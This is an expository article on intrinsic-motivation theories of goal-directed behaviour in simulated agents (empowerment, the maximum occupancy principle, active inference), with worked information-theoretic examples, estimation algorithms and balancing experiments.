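# Controllability, empowerment and occupancy as sources of goal-directed behaviour

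## What does it mean for an agent to have goals but no reward?

Intrinsic motivation is a drive that an agent computes from its own relation to its environment, with no reward from outside. Psychologists introduced the idea to explain curiosity and play in animals, and researchers in machine learning and theoretical neuroscience later gave it mathematical form. Three of the resulting theories are meant to explain purposeful behaviour in general, including the search for food and the avoidance of danger, and each derives it from a single objective. According to empowerment theory, agents seek situations in which their actions have the most influence over what they later observe. According to the maximum occupancy principle (MOP), agents act to keep the widest variety of future actions and states open, and look for food or safety only as a means to that. According to active inference, agents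 perceive and act so as to gather evidence for their own model of the world, which already includes the outcomes they expect to bring about.

### A hungry agent with no instructions

In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) put a simulated animal on a five-by-five grid. At each time step, it can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. It stores at most 30 units of energy and loses one unit per step. Two opposite corners sometimes contain food, which adds 15 units when the animal lands there. If its energy runs out, the animal can never move again.

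The animal follows only MOP, and nothing in the program rewards eating. When it has more than about 15 units stored, it wanders all over the grid and often crosses from one food corner to the other. At 15 units or fewer, its movements become much less varied and it heads for food.

An observer would conclude that the simulated animal eats because it is hungry. The program contains no instruction to eat when hungry, but Mylonas and Moreno-Bote did write in an energy store, a rule about food and a rule about death. The central difficulty in judging theories of this kind is working out how much of the apparent purpose comes from the objective and how much from those rules.

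### States, actions and policies

Nearly all the models in this field use the same mathematical framework, the Markov decision process. Its first part is a set of states. A state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) introduces MOP with a four-room grid world that has 104 locations and 101 possible energy levels, which makes 10,504 states. Being on a square with 5 units of energy is a different state from being on the same square with 80, so hunger can change the agent's behaviour even though the model has no separate mechanism for hunger.

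In each state the agent has a set of available actions. The transition probability p(s′|s,a) is the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. It may be deterministic, always choosing the same action in a given state, or it may spread its probability over several actions.

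The usual version of the frame also has a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens at each step. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) describes the agent as looking for the policy with the highest expected total of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues mostly set it to 0.99 in the four-room world, so a step a hundred moves ahead counts about 37 per cent as much as the present one. The number of future steps an objective covers is called its horizon. Discounting gives a soft horizon, whereas empowerment uses a hard one, a fixed number of steps beyond which nothing counts.

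An agent "without reward" still maximises or minimises a quantity at every step, which takes the place of the reward r, and the same algorithms often find its best policy. The difference is that nobody has assigned a number to eating, winning or reaching a particular square.

Often the agent cannot observe the whole state. The animal on the five-by-five grid knows its position and energy, but it learns whether a corner holds food only by standing on it; anywhere else its reading is a coin flip. The problem is then a partially observable Markov decision process, and the agent acts on a belief state, a probability distribution over what it cannot see, which it updates by Bayes' rule after each observation. In one version of the simulation, a full corner stays full at the next step with probability 0.8, and an empty one refills with probability 0.2. An animal that finds food in a corner and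 walks away believes the corner is full with probability 0.8 after one step, 0.68 after two and 0.61 after three. By the time it reaches the other corner, eight steps away, that probability has fallen to 0.51, close to the 0.5 it would assign with no information. The animal's policy depends on its position, energy and belief.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how unpredictable something is. For a variable whose outcomes have probabilities p, it equals −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit (Belikov (2026), *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, uses the same example). A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. Policy entropy uses the same formula to measure how unpredictable an agent's choice of action is in a given state. An animal that picks evenly among five moves has a policy entropy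 of 2.32 bits, while one that goes straight to the food has a policy entropy near zero. Papers on MOP generally use natural logarithms, which give entropy in nats; one bit is about 0.69 nats.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It equals the entropy of the second variable minus the entropy that remains once the first is known. Suppose an agent steps left or right with equal probability and always lands where it meant to. An observer has one bit of uncertainty about where the agent will land before seeing its action and none afterwards, so the mutual information between action and outcome is one bit. If the floor is slippery and one step in ten carries the agent to the wrong side, knowing the action leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and the mutual information falls to 0.53 bits. If the agent slips half the time, knowing its action doesn't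 help predict the outcome, and the mutual information is zero.

On that last floor, the outcome is still as unpredictable as a fair coin toss. Entropy measures all the variety in outcomes, whereas mutual information measures only the variety that the agent's actions account for. This makes mutual information a natural measure of controllability, or how far actions determine outcomes. But an agent that always steps left on a perfectly firm floor also has zero mutual information, because its outcome never varies, even though it has complete control. Empowerment avoids this problem by measuring how much information the actions could carry if the agent chose them to carry as much as possible.

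### Intrinsic and extrinsic reward

According to *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019), the psychological concept of intrinsic motivation arose because older theories of learning, based on drives and conditioning, had trouble explaining why animals spontaneously work at puzzles or can learn a response followed only by a sudden light. The founders of self-determination theory, a psychological theory of human motivation, defined intrinsic motivation as doing something "for its inherent satisfactions rather than for some separable consequence" (quoted in *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). Aubret and colleagues give the example of two students doing the same mathematics homework, one because it is interesting and the other for the grade.

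Whether a motivation is intrinsic depends on the reason for acting, not on whether the signal comes from inside the body. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), a later survey by the same three researchers, gives the standard example of hunger. Hunger arises inside the animal, but an animal that looks for food because of it is extrinsically motivated, since the outcome that counts comes from the environment. A modeller who rewarded the grid animal for filling its energy store would likewise be giving it an extrinsic reward, even though the store is internal.

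Mathematical work needs a sharper criterion. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues define an intrinsic reward as any reward signal that depends on the agent's policy or on the transition probabilities. Such a signal can change as the policy improves or as the agent learns how its world works. Every other reward is extrinsic, a fixed function of states and actions. Under this definition, even a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays alive is extrinsic. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues give this reward to the conventional agents they compare with MOP.

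Belikov counts a reward as intrinsic if the agent can compute it from what it observes during its lifetime, without access to hidden properties of the environment. A reward based on an energy gauge that the agent can read would seem to be intrinsic by Belikov's definition but not by the MOP paper's. So the claim that an agent has "no extrinsic reward" depends partly on the definition used, and it needs checking against what the modeller wrote down.

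### Three senses of "goal-directed"

The claim that goals emerge without reward also depends on what "goal-directed" means. In the weakest sense, behaviour is goal-directed if it looks aimed at an end. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues make this kind of claim when they write that "to the human eye" their agents' behaviours look goal-directed. The philosophical background is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarises this as the view that no observer-independent fact settles whether a system has goals, and that we can only ask how well beliefs and desires describe its behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) similarly concludes that goal-directedness has no objective measure. One difficulty is that the same behaviour can fit many goals. For example, a tennis player who wins may have been trying to win, to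 win by a certain margin or to finish within the hour.

An experiment in the MOP paper shows both the appeal and the weakness of this sense. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave one agent an explicit reward for eating and a bonus for varied action, and found that it ate less often as they raised the weight of the bonus. A MOP agent, which had no reward for food, also ate less often as they enlarged its energy store, and the two curves have much the same shape. The researchers conclude that an agent does not need a reward to behave in a goal-directed way. That is fair, but the result also means that an observer with only the eating rates could not tell which of the two agents had food as its goal.

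A more demanding sense of having a goal requires the agent to reach the same end from many starting points and around obstacles. Biologists and systems theorists call this equifinality. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* contrasts it with a leaf in the wind, which goes wherever the wind takes it. According to *What does it mean to be an agent?*, a goal-directed system compensates for disturbances that would otherwise have kept it from its end state. An experimenter can test for this by moving an animal or blocking its path and seeing whether it still reaches the same end.

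López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, object that this is too broad. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a living cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour, but someone sets the thermostat's target, whereas a cell's norms come from maintaining itself. By that standard, the grid animal is arguably like the thermostat, because its designers made zero energy fatal and no process within it did.

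The third sense comes from the study of animal learning and requires that a represented goal guide the behaviour. A rat may press a lever with a representation of the food in memory, or it may press out of habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes this as the central distinction between two kinds of voluntary behaviour. The two can look identical, so researchers intervene to tell them apart. *Hierarchical Action Control* defines an action as goal-directed if it is sensitive to changes both in its causal link to its consequences and in the value of those consequences. If the lever stops producing food, or the rat no longer wants the food, a goal-directed rat presses less, while a rat acting from habit carries on.

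Whether the grid animal passes this test depends on whether its policy is recomputed. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compute the policy in advance for every combination of position, energy and belief, and the animal then looks up what to do. If they changed what food does and recomputed the policy, the animal's behaviour would change accordingly, but with the old policy it would keep visiting corners that no longer fed it, like the rat with a habit. The sensitivity to consequences is in the planning computation, and no part of the finished policy stores food as a goal. Most experiments on empowerment, MOP and active inference establish goal-directedness only in the first or second sense. Active inference comes nearest to the third sense, because its agents have an explicit distribution over the outcomes they expect and therefore try to bring about.

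### Viability and homeostasis

Discussions of survival in this literature often conflate viability with homeostasis. Viability means keeping internal variables within the range in which the agent can continue to act. For the grid animal, that range is any energy level from 1 to 30. Zero is an absorbing state, one that the agent cannot leave, and represents death. Homeostasis means holding an internal variable near a set point despite disturbances, as mammals do with body temperature by sweating, panting or moving into the shade. Homeostasis is stricter than viability, because an animal whose energy swings between 2 and 30 indefinitely is viable even though it isn't holding its energy near a set point.

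The wording of the papers can obscure the difference between viability and homeostasis. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote write that risk, the term in active inference that penalises a gap between predicted and preferred outcomes, enforces homeostatic behaviour. Yet in their simulation the preferred distribution is uniform over all positions and energy levels except zero energy, which gets a low probability. The agent prefers to stay viable, but it has no set point to defend, since an energy of 20 is no more preferred than an energy of 3. To show homeostasis, experimenters would have to push the agent's energy away from its usual level and measure how far and how fast it returns. The survival measure they report, average lifespan, is evidence only about viability.

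## How is an agent's control over its future measured?

Engineers had a test for controllability long before anyone proposed control as a motive. In control theory, a system is controllable if suitable inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. It is observable if someone who sees only its inputs and outputs can work out its state. For example, the state of a cart on a rail is its position and velocity. A motor can bring the cart to any combination of the two, so the cart is controllable. It is also observable with a position sensor, because velocity can be worked out from changes in position, but not with only a speedometer, which doesn't show where the cart is on the rail.

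Both tests count dimensions. For a linear system, the engineer builds a matrix from the equations of motion, and its rank is the number of independent directions in which the inputs can move the state. The cart scores two out of two whether its motor is strong or weak, and even if the rail shakes randomly. *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), presents empowerment as a joint measure of controllability and observability without these limits. Empowerment is measured in bits, so it can take any value from zero upwards. It also applies to grids and board games, where dimension means little.

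### Empowerment as the capacity of a channel

The definition dates from 2005. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, treat an agent's surroundings as a communication channel. In information theory, a channel carries a signal from a sender to a receiver, perhaps garbling it on the way, and the channel's capacity is the most information that the received signal can contain about the sent one. Here the agent is both sender and receiver. It sends a sequence of n actions into the world, and it receives whatever its sensors read after the last of them. Its n-step empowerment in state s is the capacity of that channel:

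Eₙ(s) = max over p(a₁,…,aₙ) of I(A₁,…,Aₙ ; Sₜ₊ₙ | s)

I is the mutual information between the action sequence and the later observation. The maximum is over all probability distributions over the possible action sequences, with the transition probabilities held fixed. The result therefore depends on the world and on the agent's body and sensors, but not on its habits. An agent that always steps left on a firm floor still has one bit of one-step empowerment, because it could have stepped right.

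Maximising also helps separate causation from association. Mutual information is symmetric, so a high value doesn't show whether an action produces an outcome or merely accompanies it. If an animal shelters whenever clouds gather, its sheltering will be strongly associated with rain an hour later. Klyubin and colleagues point out that capacity presupposes complete control over the input. The modeller therefore computes it by setting the actions independently of the clouds, which removes the association between sheltering and rain.

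Only effects that the agent can perceive count towards its empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues use the example of turning a page with the left or right hand. If the agent senses only which page is open, both actions have the same result, so choosing between them adds nothing to its empowerment. The choice does add to it if the agent can also feel its hands.

In a second 2005 paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv test how perception affects empowerment by adding a box to an infinite grid. The agent can move in four directions or stay put, and the horizon is five steps. With no box in reach, it can end up in any of 61 cells, which gives an empowerment of 5.93 bits. A box that it can't move blocks some paths, which lowers empowerment slightly in nearby cells, to 5.86 bits at worst. A box that it can push and see raises empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because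 the agent can reach the same cell with the box left in different places. When they remove the box's position from the sensor, empowerment returns to 5.93 bits everywhere. The agent can still push the box, but the measure no longer includes the box's position.

An agent's empowerment also depends on what it knows about its current state. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, describe an agent with four moves on an infinite grid whose sensor reports its coordinates. If the agent knows where it is, its four moves lead to four distinct readings, so it has 2 bits of empowerment. If it has no idea where it is, the reading after a move carries no information about which move it made, so its empowerment is zero. Knowing more about the current state never lowers empowerment on average, and often raises it.

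### Two ways to break down the same number

Mutual information splits into a difference of entropies in two ways. Written in terms of outcomes, it is

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|A),

the variety of outcomes minus the unpredictability that remains once the action is known. An agent scores highly when it can bring about many different outcomes and each follows reliably from what it does. Standing next to a flickering screen adds variety to its observations, but knowing the action doesn't make the flicker any more predictable, so the screen adds equally to both terms and cancels out. A bonus for varied observations alone would keep the agent in front of the screen. The outcome form also resembles part of expected free energy, the score that active inference gives to plans.

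Written in terms of actions, the same quantity is

I(A; S′) = H(A) − H(A|S′),

the variety of actions minus what the outcome leaves unknown about them. In this form, an agent has control to the extent that someone who saw only the result could work out what it had done. Having a hundred possible actions is worth nothing if they all leave the same trace.

The two forms are always equal, but the outcome form requires a model that predicts observations from actions, while the action form requires one that infers actions from observations. The choice between them matters when they cannot be computed exactly.

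### Two steps on a grid

On an open grid with five actions (four moves and staying put), there are 25 two-step sequences, which lead to 13 different cells. Five sequences bring the agent back to its starting cell, such as north then south, or staying put twice. Two lead to each of the four neighbouring cells, two to each of the four diagonal cells, and one to each of the four cells two steps away in a straight line.

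If the agent picks all 25 sequences equally often, it ends up back at the start one time in five, and the outcomes have an entropy of 3.54 bits. Only the choice of actions is random, so this entropy is also the mutual information. The action form gives the same answer: 25 equally likely sequences have an entropy of 4.64 bits, and knowing the final cell leaves an average of 1.10 bits of uncertainty about which sequence the agent used, so the difference is again 3.54 bits.

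The agent does best by favouring sequences whose destinations few other sequences reach, so that it reaches all 13 cells equally often. This gives an empowerment of log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. Salge and colleagues show that in any world without noise, empowerment reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach. From a walled corner of the same grid, the agent can reach only 6 cells in two steps, so its empowerment there is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, which is 1.12 bits lower. Neither calculation requires the agent to prefer one cell over another.

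Counting outcomes no longer works when actions are noisy. On the slippery floor, where one step in ten goes the wrong way, the agent can still reach both sides, so a count would give one bit. But the mutual information is only 0.53 bits when the agent steps left and right equally often. Both actions have the same error rate, so no other mixture of them gives higher mutual information, and the agent's empowerment is 0.53 bits.

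### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

In most noisy worlds the actions aren't symmetric, and the best mixture is hard to guess. The standard way to find it is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which information theorists developed in 1972 for communication channels. It works as follows:

1. Give every action sequence an initial probability, usually the same for all. None can start at zero, because the later steps only multiply probabilities and would never revive it.
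2. Work out the overall probability p(s′) of each outcome under this mixture.
3. Score each sequence by how far its own outcomes differ from the overall distribution: d(a) = Σ p(s′|a) log₂ [p(s′|a) / p(s′)]. The average of these scores, weighted by the current probabilities, is the current estimate of empowerment.
4. Multiply the probability of each sequence by 2 to the power of its score, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.
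5. Repeat from the second step until the estimate hardly changes.

Suppose an agent stands below a ledge. If it stays put, it always remains on the ground. If it jumps, it lands on the ledge half the time and otherwise falls back. The algorithm starts with an equal mixture and then gradually shifts towards staying put, whose outcome is more reliable:

| Stage | Probability of jumping | Score for staying | Score for jumping | Estimated empowerment |
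|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.415 bits | 0.208 bits | 0.311 bits |
| After one update | 0.46 | 0.381 bits | 0.244 bits | 0.317 bits |
| At convergence | 0.40 | 0.322 bits | 0.322 bits | 0.322 bits |

At convergence both actions have the same score, so shifting probability from one to the other gains nothing. On the open grid, a single update is enough. The one sequence leading two cells north starts with a score of 4.64 bits, and each of the five that return to the start has a score of 2.32 bits. The update multiplies the probability of the first by 25 and of each of the five by 5. After rescaling, every cell has a probability of exactly one in 13.

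The mixture of actions that the algorithm finds is used to measure a state's empowerment. Salge and colleagues stress that it differs from the policy of an agent that seeks empowerment. Such an agent compares the empowerment of the states it could move to and heads for the one with the most. It does not have to choose actions in the mixture's proportions, such as jumping 40 per cent of the time.

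### Why the horizon is expensive

Each pass of the algorithm goes through every action sequence and every outcome, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. With five actions there are 25 sequences of two steps, 3,125 of five steps and almost 9.8 million of ten. The number of reachable cells on the open grid grows much more slowly, to 221 after ten steps, so nearly all the sequences end in the same cell as others. An agent that compares states must also repeat the calculation for each one.

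Salge and colleagues reduce the computation in noise-free worlds by trying a random sample of action sequences and counting the distinct outcomes. If a random sequence reaches a given state with probability p, the probability that at least one of m samples reaches it is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. In their simulations with ten possible outcomes, fewer than 50 samples gave a good estimate when the outcomes were equally likely, but uneven distributions needed many more. The estimate approaches the true value from below, and distant cells are the easiest to miss. On the open grid, only one ten-step sequence in 9.8 million goes ten cells north, so a modest sample would count few of the agent's furthest destinations.

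Another shortcut, which Salge and colleagues (2013) call "impoverished empowerment", builds long plans out of short ones. At each stage, the method keeps only the few short action sequences that contribute most to empowerment and extends them from their end points. A little noise helps because it makes neighbouring end points overlap, so the method favours sequences that spread out. Without noise, two sequences that end in neighbouring cells count as much as two that end far apart.

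A longer horizon isn't always better, even with unlimited computing power. Klyubin and colleagues computed empowerment for every cell of a walled maze of 100 cells. At one step, the values run from 1 to 2.32 bits and reflect only the walls next to the agent, so the middle of a small locked room scores as high as an open field. At ten steps, they run from 4.50 to 6.41 bits and are highest in cells with good access to the rest of the maze. At 100 steps, the agent can reach every cell from every other, so empowerment is 6.64 bits everywhere and gives the agent no reason to prefer one place to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an all-powerful and all-knowing agent sees no structure in its world. The modeller has to choose a horizon that is neither too short nor too long, and the definition of empowerment doesn't specify how.

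### Estimates for larger worlds

Positions, speeds and angles vary continuously, so the sum over outcomes in the Blahut–Arimoto score becomes an integral, which usually has no exact solution. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, approximate the integral by the Monte Carlo method, averaging over randomly drawn outcomes. Their agent learns the transition probabilities from experience by Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that gives a margin of uncertainty with every prediction. It looks several steps ahead by feeding each prediction into the next. The method still requires a list of action sequences, which grows exponentially with the number of steps.

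Measuring empowerment in a continuous world also requires noise. Without it, an infinitely precise sensor could distinguish the positions of a cart after two slightly different pushes. Every action sequence would then have its own outcome, and empowerment would be at its maximum almost everywhere. Jung and colleagues therefore add a small amount of random noise to simulations that have none, and interpret it as the limited resolution of real sensors or motors. This is realistic, but the size of the noise partly determines the result. Halving its spread lets the agent distinguish about twice as many positions, which can raise empowerment by as much as one bit for each dimension the agent senses. Empowerment in a continuous world is a sound way to compare states within one model, but the absolute number of bits means little without the noise level.

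If the system obeys smooth equations of motion, a linear approximation removes the need to list action sequences. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) sets out the single-agent version. The modeller first works out how the system would move with no control, then computes how sensitive the final state is to a small push at each earlier moment. With sensor noise added, the result is a linear Gaussian channel, whose capacity has a known solution. The channel splits into independent directions, and a direction with signal power P and effective noise N carries ½ log₂(1 + P/N) bits. A procedure called water-filling divides a limited power budget among them. For example, if the budget is 3 units and two directions have effective noise of 1 and 2, the best division gives 2 units to the less noisy direction and 1 to the other, for a total of 1.08 bits. With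 a budget of 1 unit, all the power would go to the less noisy direction.

For a linear system, the matrix of sensitivities is the same matrix whose rank engineers use to test controllability. The rank counts the directions that the inputs can affect, and water-filling measures how much information each direction carries. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* cites 2024 work on dynamical systems by Tiomkin and colleagues as extending the measure from a final state to a whole sequence of states. A linear approximation is fast to compute, but it describes only small departures from the uncontrolled path, so it can miss a wall or a ledge a little further away. The modeller must also set both the noise and the budget.

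An agent that sees through a camera poses a harder problem, because predicting whole images is difficult. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, avoid prediction by starting from the action form of the mutual information, H(A) − H(A|S′). The first term concerns only the agent's own mixture of actions. For the second, they train a neural network, the decoder, to guess which actions the agent took from the images before and after. The guesses give a lower bound:

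I(A; S′) ≥ H(A) + average of log q(actions | start, outcome),

where q is the probability that the decoder assigned to the actions that the agent really took. The bound follows from the fact that no decoder can do better on average than the true probabilities, and it is exact when the decoder matches them. The world's transition probabilities never have to be written down, since the agent can estimate the average by acting and recording what happens.

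Training alternates between teaching the decoder to recover past actions and shifting the mixture of actions towards sequences that the decoder can recover, with a limit on how varied the mixture may become. Another network learns to estimate empowerment directly from an image. In small worlds where Mohamed and Rezende could also compute empowerment exactly, the estimated and exact values led to matching behaviour.

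A low value from this method can mean that the agent has little control or that the decoder is poor. On the open grid, a decoder that had learned nothing and gave all 25 sequences the same probability would yield a bound of zero, although the agent has 3.70 bits of empowerment. The method is likely to underestimate empowerment in parts of the world that the agent has seldom visited.

*Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Massari, Biehl and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler substitute based on the outcome form. Two networks learn to predict the next observation, but only one receives the agent's latest action. The agent's intrinsic reward is how much knowing the action improves the prediction. Massari and colleagues derive a link to empowerment from three assumptions, one of which is that the two networks' internal codes can be treated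 as the same variable. Even if all three hold, the method measures information under the agent's actual actions, whereas empowerment is the maximum over possible ways of choosing actions.

### Plans that can react

In open-loop empowerment, the original definition, the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions in advance and reads its sensors only at the end. In closed-loop empowerment, later actions may depend on what the agent observes along the way, as they do in nearly all real behaviour.

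An unreliable step illustrates the difference. Suppose an agent starts on the left of two squares and can make two moves. On each move it can stay, which always works, or try to cross to the other square, which works nine times in ten. If it must choose both moves in advance, its best plan for reaching the right-hand square is to cross once and stay once, which succeeds with probability 0.9. Planning to cross twice is worse, because the second crossing usually takes it back. If the agent can see where it is after the first move, it can cross again only when the first attempt has failed, which raises its probability of success to 0.99. Its empowerment rises from 0.76 to 0.96 bits, even though its body and the floor are unchanged.

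Salge and colleagues expected in 2013 that feedback would make little difference in most scenarios and would greatly increase the computation required. Feedback can't reduce empowerment, because every fixed action sequence is also a policy that ignores its observations, so the closed-loop maximum is taken over a set that includes every open-loop option (*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, 2026).

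In the closed-loop version, observations influence actions, so ordinary mutual information between the two histories mixes the agent's effect on the world with the world's effect on the agent. A thermometer that the agent only reacts to would appear to be under its control. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge* therefore uses directed information, which counts only the information flowing from actions to later observations.

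### What an agent could do and what it does

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two quantities that researchers often confuse. Potential empowerment is the capacity that Klyubin and colleagues defined, the most control that an agent could exert from a given state. Effective empowerment is the mutual information that a particular set of policies achieves. In the paper's example, a hiker who stays at a summit has high potential empowerment because many trails lead down from it, and hikers who take different trails turn that potential into effective empowerment.

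On the two-step grid, potential empowerment is 3.70 bits in any open cell, regardless of how the agent behaves. An agent that always walks two cells north has an effective empowerment of zero, because its actions never vary. An agent that chooses among the four straight-line destinations with equal probability has an effective empowerment of 2 bits, and one that chooses among all 25 action sequences with equal probability has 3.54 bits.

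Ji and colleagues use closed-loop skills instead of fixed action sequences. A skill is a policy with a label z, and π(a|s,z) is the probability that an agent following skill z takes action a in state s. They replace the fixed horizon with a random stopping time whose average length depends on the discount factor γ. Effective empowerment is I(Z; S₊), the mutual information between the label and the state S₊ at the stopping time. Potential empowerment is the highest value of I(Z; S₊) that any set of skills could achieve from the same starting state.

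Many machine-learning methods that claim to maximise empowerment maximise only effective empowerment. They teach an agent a set of distinguishable skills from a given starting point, but don't teach it to look for better starting points. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) do both in *Scaling Empowered Agents*. One policy learns skills, and a classifier predicts from the results which skill the agent was using. The classifier's success gives an approximate lower bound on effective empowerment, which can't exceed potential empowerment. A second policy uses this estimate as its reward and moves to states from which many skills work.

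Designers still have to decide which outcomes count. In Craftax-Classic, a survival game similar to a two-dimensional Minecraft, Ji and colleagues compute empowerment only over the agent's inventory. They exclude its health, hunger and thirst, because an agent empowered over its health would have to be able to lower it as well as raise it. In another environment, where a simulated four-legged robot can kick a ball, they run one version with all 42 variables and one with only the ball's position. Restricting the outcomes directs the agent towards a part of the world that the designers consider important, although it doesn't reward any particular outcome. As the example of the box on the grid showed, this choice can strongly affect the measure.

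### Telic controllability, a rival measure

Empowerment measures how many outcomes an agent can distinguish and bring about, and gives no extra weight to those that matter for a goal. Ji and colleagues prove that in a continuous world a state can have unlimited potential empowerment and yet offer almost no advantage for a task given later. Empowerment also gives the same weight to an outcome that takes precise control and one that the agent could reach almost by accident.

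Telic controllability (from the Greek *telos*, an end or purpose) is defined relative to a goal. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, define a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. Distributions that the goal ranks as equal form a single "telic state". For someone who only wants to get to the park, all routes there belong to the same telic state. If the person also wants coffee on the way, the routes that pass the café belong to a different telic state from the rest. A goal is controllable if the agent can reach the corresponding telic state within a limit on the complexity of its policy.

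The grid shows how this can differ from empowerment. Suppose an agent with no particular aim picks each action at random from the five available, and the complexity of a policy is the number of bits by which its behaviour diverges from this default. Random behaviour leads to the cell two steps north once in 25 attempts, so getting there for certain requires log₂ 25, or 4.64 bits. A diagonal cell, which two of the 25 sequences reach, requires 3.64 bits, and returning to the start requires 2.32. With a limit of 4 bits, the agent can reliably reach nine of the 13 cells but not the four that are two steps away in a straight line, whereas empowerment counts all 13 equally.

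This makes telic controllability better suited to an agent with a known purpose and limited planning ability. But it depends on a default policy and a complexity limit, much as empowerment depends on a horizon and a choice of sensors. It also can't give an agent its first goal, because calculating it requires a ranking of experiences that someone has to supply.

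## Does seeking control produce purposeful behaviour?

Empowerment is a score for states, so a model also needs a rule that turns the scores into actions. The simplest is the greedy rule described earlier, in which the agent moves to the neighbouring state with the most empowerment. In a walled room, the agent moves away from the walls until no neighbouring state scores higher, then stays there.

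The other common rule uses empowerment as a reward. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues define the resulting policy as the one that maximises the expected value of E(s₀) + γE(s₁) + γ²E(s₂) + …, where E(s) is the potential empowerment of state s. The two rules differ when an agent must pass through a state with less empowerment to reach one with more. Suppose an agent is in a small room with 3 bits of empowerment, and a doorway with 2 bits leads to a hall with 4. A greedy agent never enters the doorway. An agent with empowerment as its reward compares 3 bits at every future step with 2 bits for one step and 4 bits at every step after that, so it crosses whenever γ is above 0.5. This agent has two horizons, one inside the empowerment calculation and one that determines how long it will accept less control to get more later.

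### Balancing a pendulum

The best-known demonstrations involve balancing. The modeller supplies equations of motion, a motor and a way to calculate empowerment, but no reward for being upright. In *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, Catenacci Volpi and Polani write that maximising empowerment alone makes a pendulum, a bicycle and a marine vehicle behave as they would under a natural reward for balance.

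An agent can have more control over a pendulum when it is upright and about to fall, because instability magnifies small actions. In units of time where a hanging pendulum takes about 6.3 units to swing back and forth once, a small push that moves it by at most some distance d would move an upright pendulum by 10d after three units, and the effect would still be growing. If the agent can vary its push, and the resulting spread in d equals the noise in its sensor, then by the formula for a Gaussian channel, ½ log₂(1 + P/N), the push carries at most 0.5 bits when the pendulum hangs down and 3.3 bits when it is upright. The agent can make an upright pendulum fall either way with little effort, but it has that choice only while the pendulum stays up.

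The explanation depends on the noise entering at the end, in the sensor, as it does in the calculation above. If a random gust as strong as the push also hits the pendulum at the start, the instability magnifies the gust as much as the push. The upright pendulum then has an empowerment of about 0.5 bits and the hanging one up to 0.3, so the upright position loses most of its advantage. Empowerment favours unstable balance points when the agent can act precisely and few other forces disturb the system.

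Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, report how well such controllers balance. Earlier controllers for continuous systems calculated empowerment around a path with no motor commands, then pushed in whichever direction increased empowerment fastest. They therefore measured control using different actions from those the agent carried out, and finding the direction required second derivatives of the equations of motion. Chung and colleagues' controller instead uses model predictive control. It simulates many candidate plans, calculates how much control the agent would have around each one, carries out the first action of the best plan it has found, and plans again. Unlike the earlier controllers, it rates plans rather than states and needs only first derivatives.

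A single pendulum, a pole on a moving cart and a double pendulum each started hanging down. After an initial period for swinging up, each was scored on the proportion of time it spent within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of upright. A pendulum at a random angle would be in that range about 3 per cent of the time. With empowerment as the only objective, the single pendulum was upright for 23 to 59 per cent of the time and the pole on the cart for 22 to 81 per cent, depending on which of four methods was used to search for plans. The double pendulum, which counted as upright only when both links were, was upright no more than 3 per cent of the time. So empowerment favours the upright position, but whether the agent reaches it and stays there depends heavily on the search method and the system.

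Chung and colleagues also dropped a simulated one-legged hopping robot from a height. It landed in a position where it had little control, got up without being rewarded for it, and settled in a crouch, which offers more control than standing straight. An older empowerment controller failed at the same task. The recovery is better evidence of purpose than balancing alone, because the robot returned to a stable posture after a large disturbance. The crouch also shows that the most controllable posture need not be the one a designer would choose as the goal.

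### Changing the surroundings

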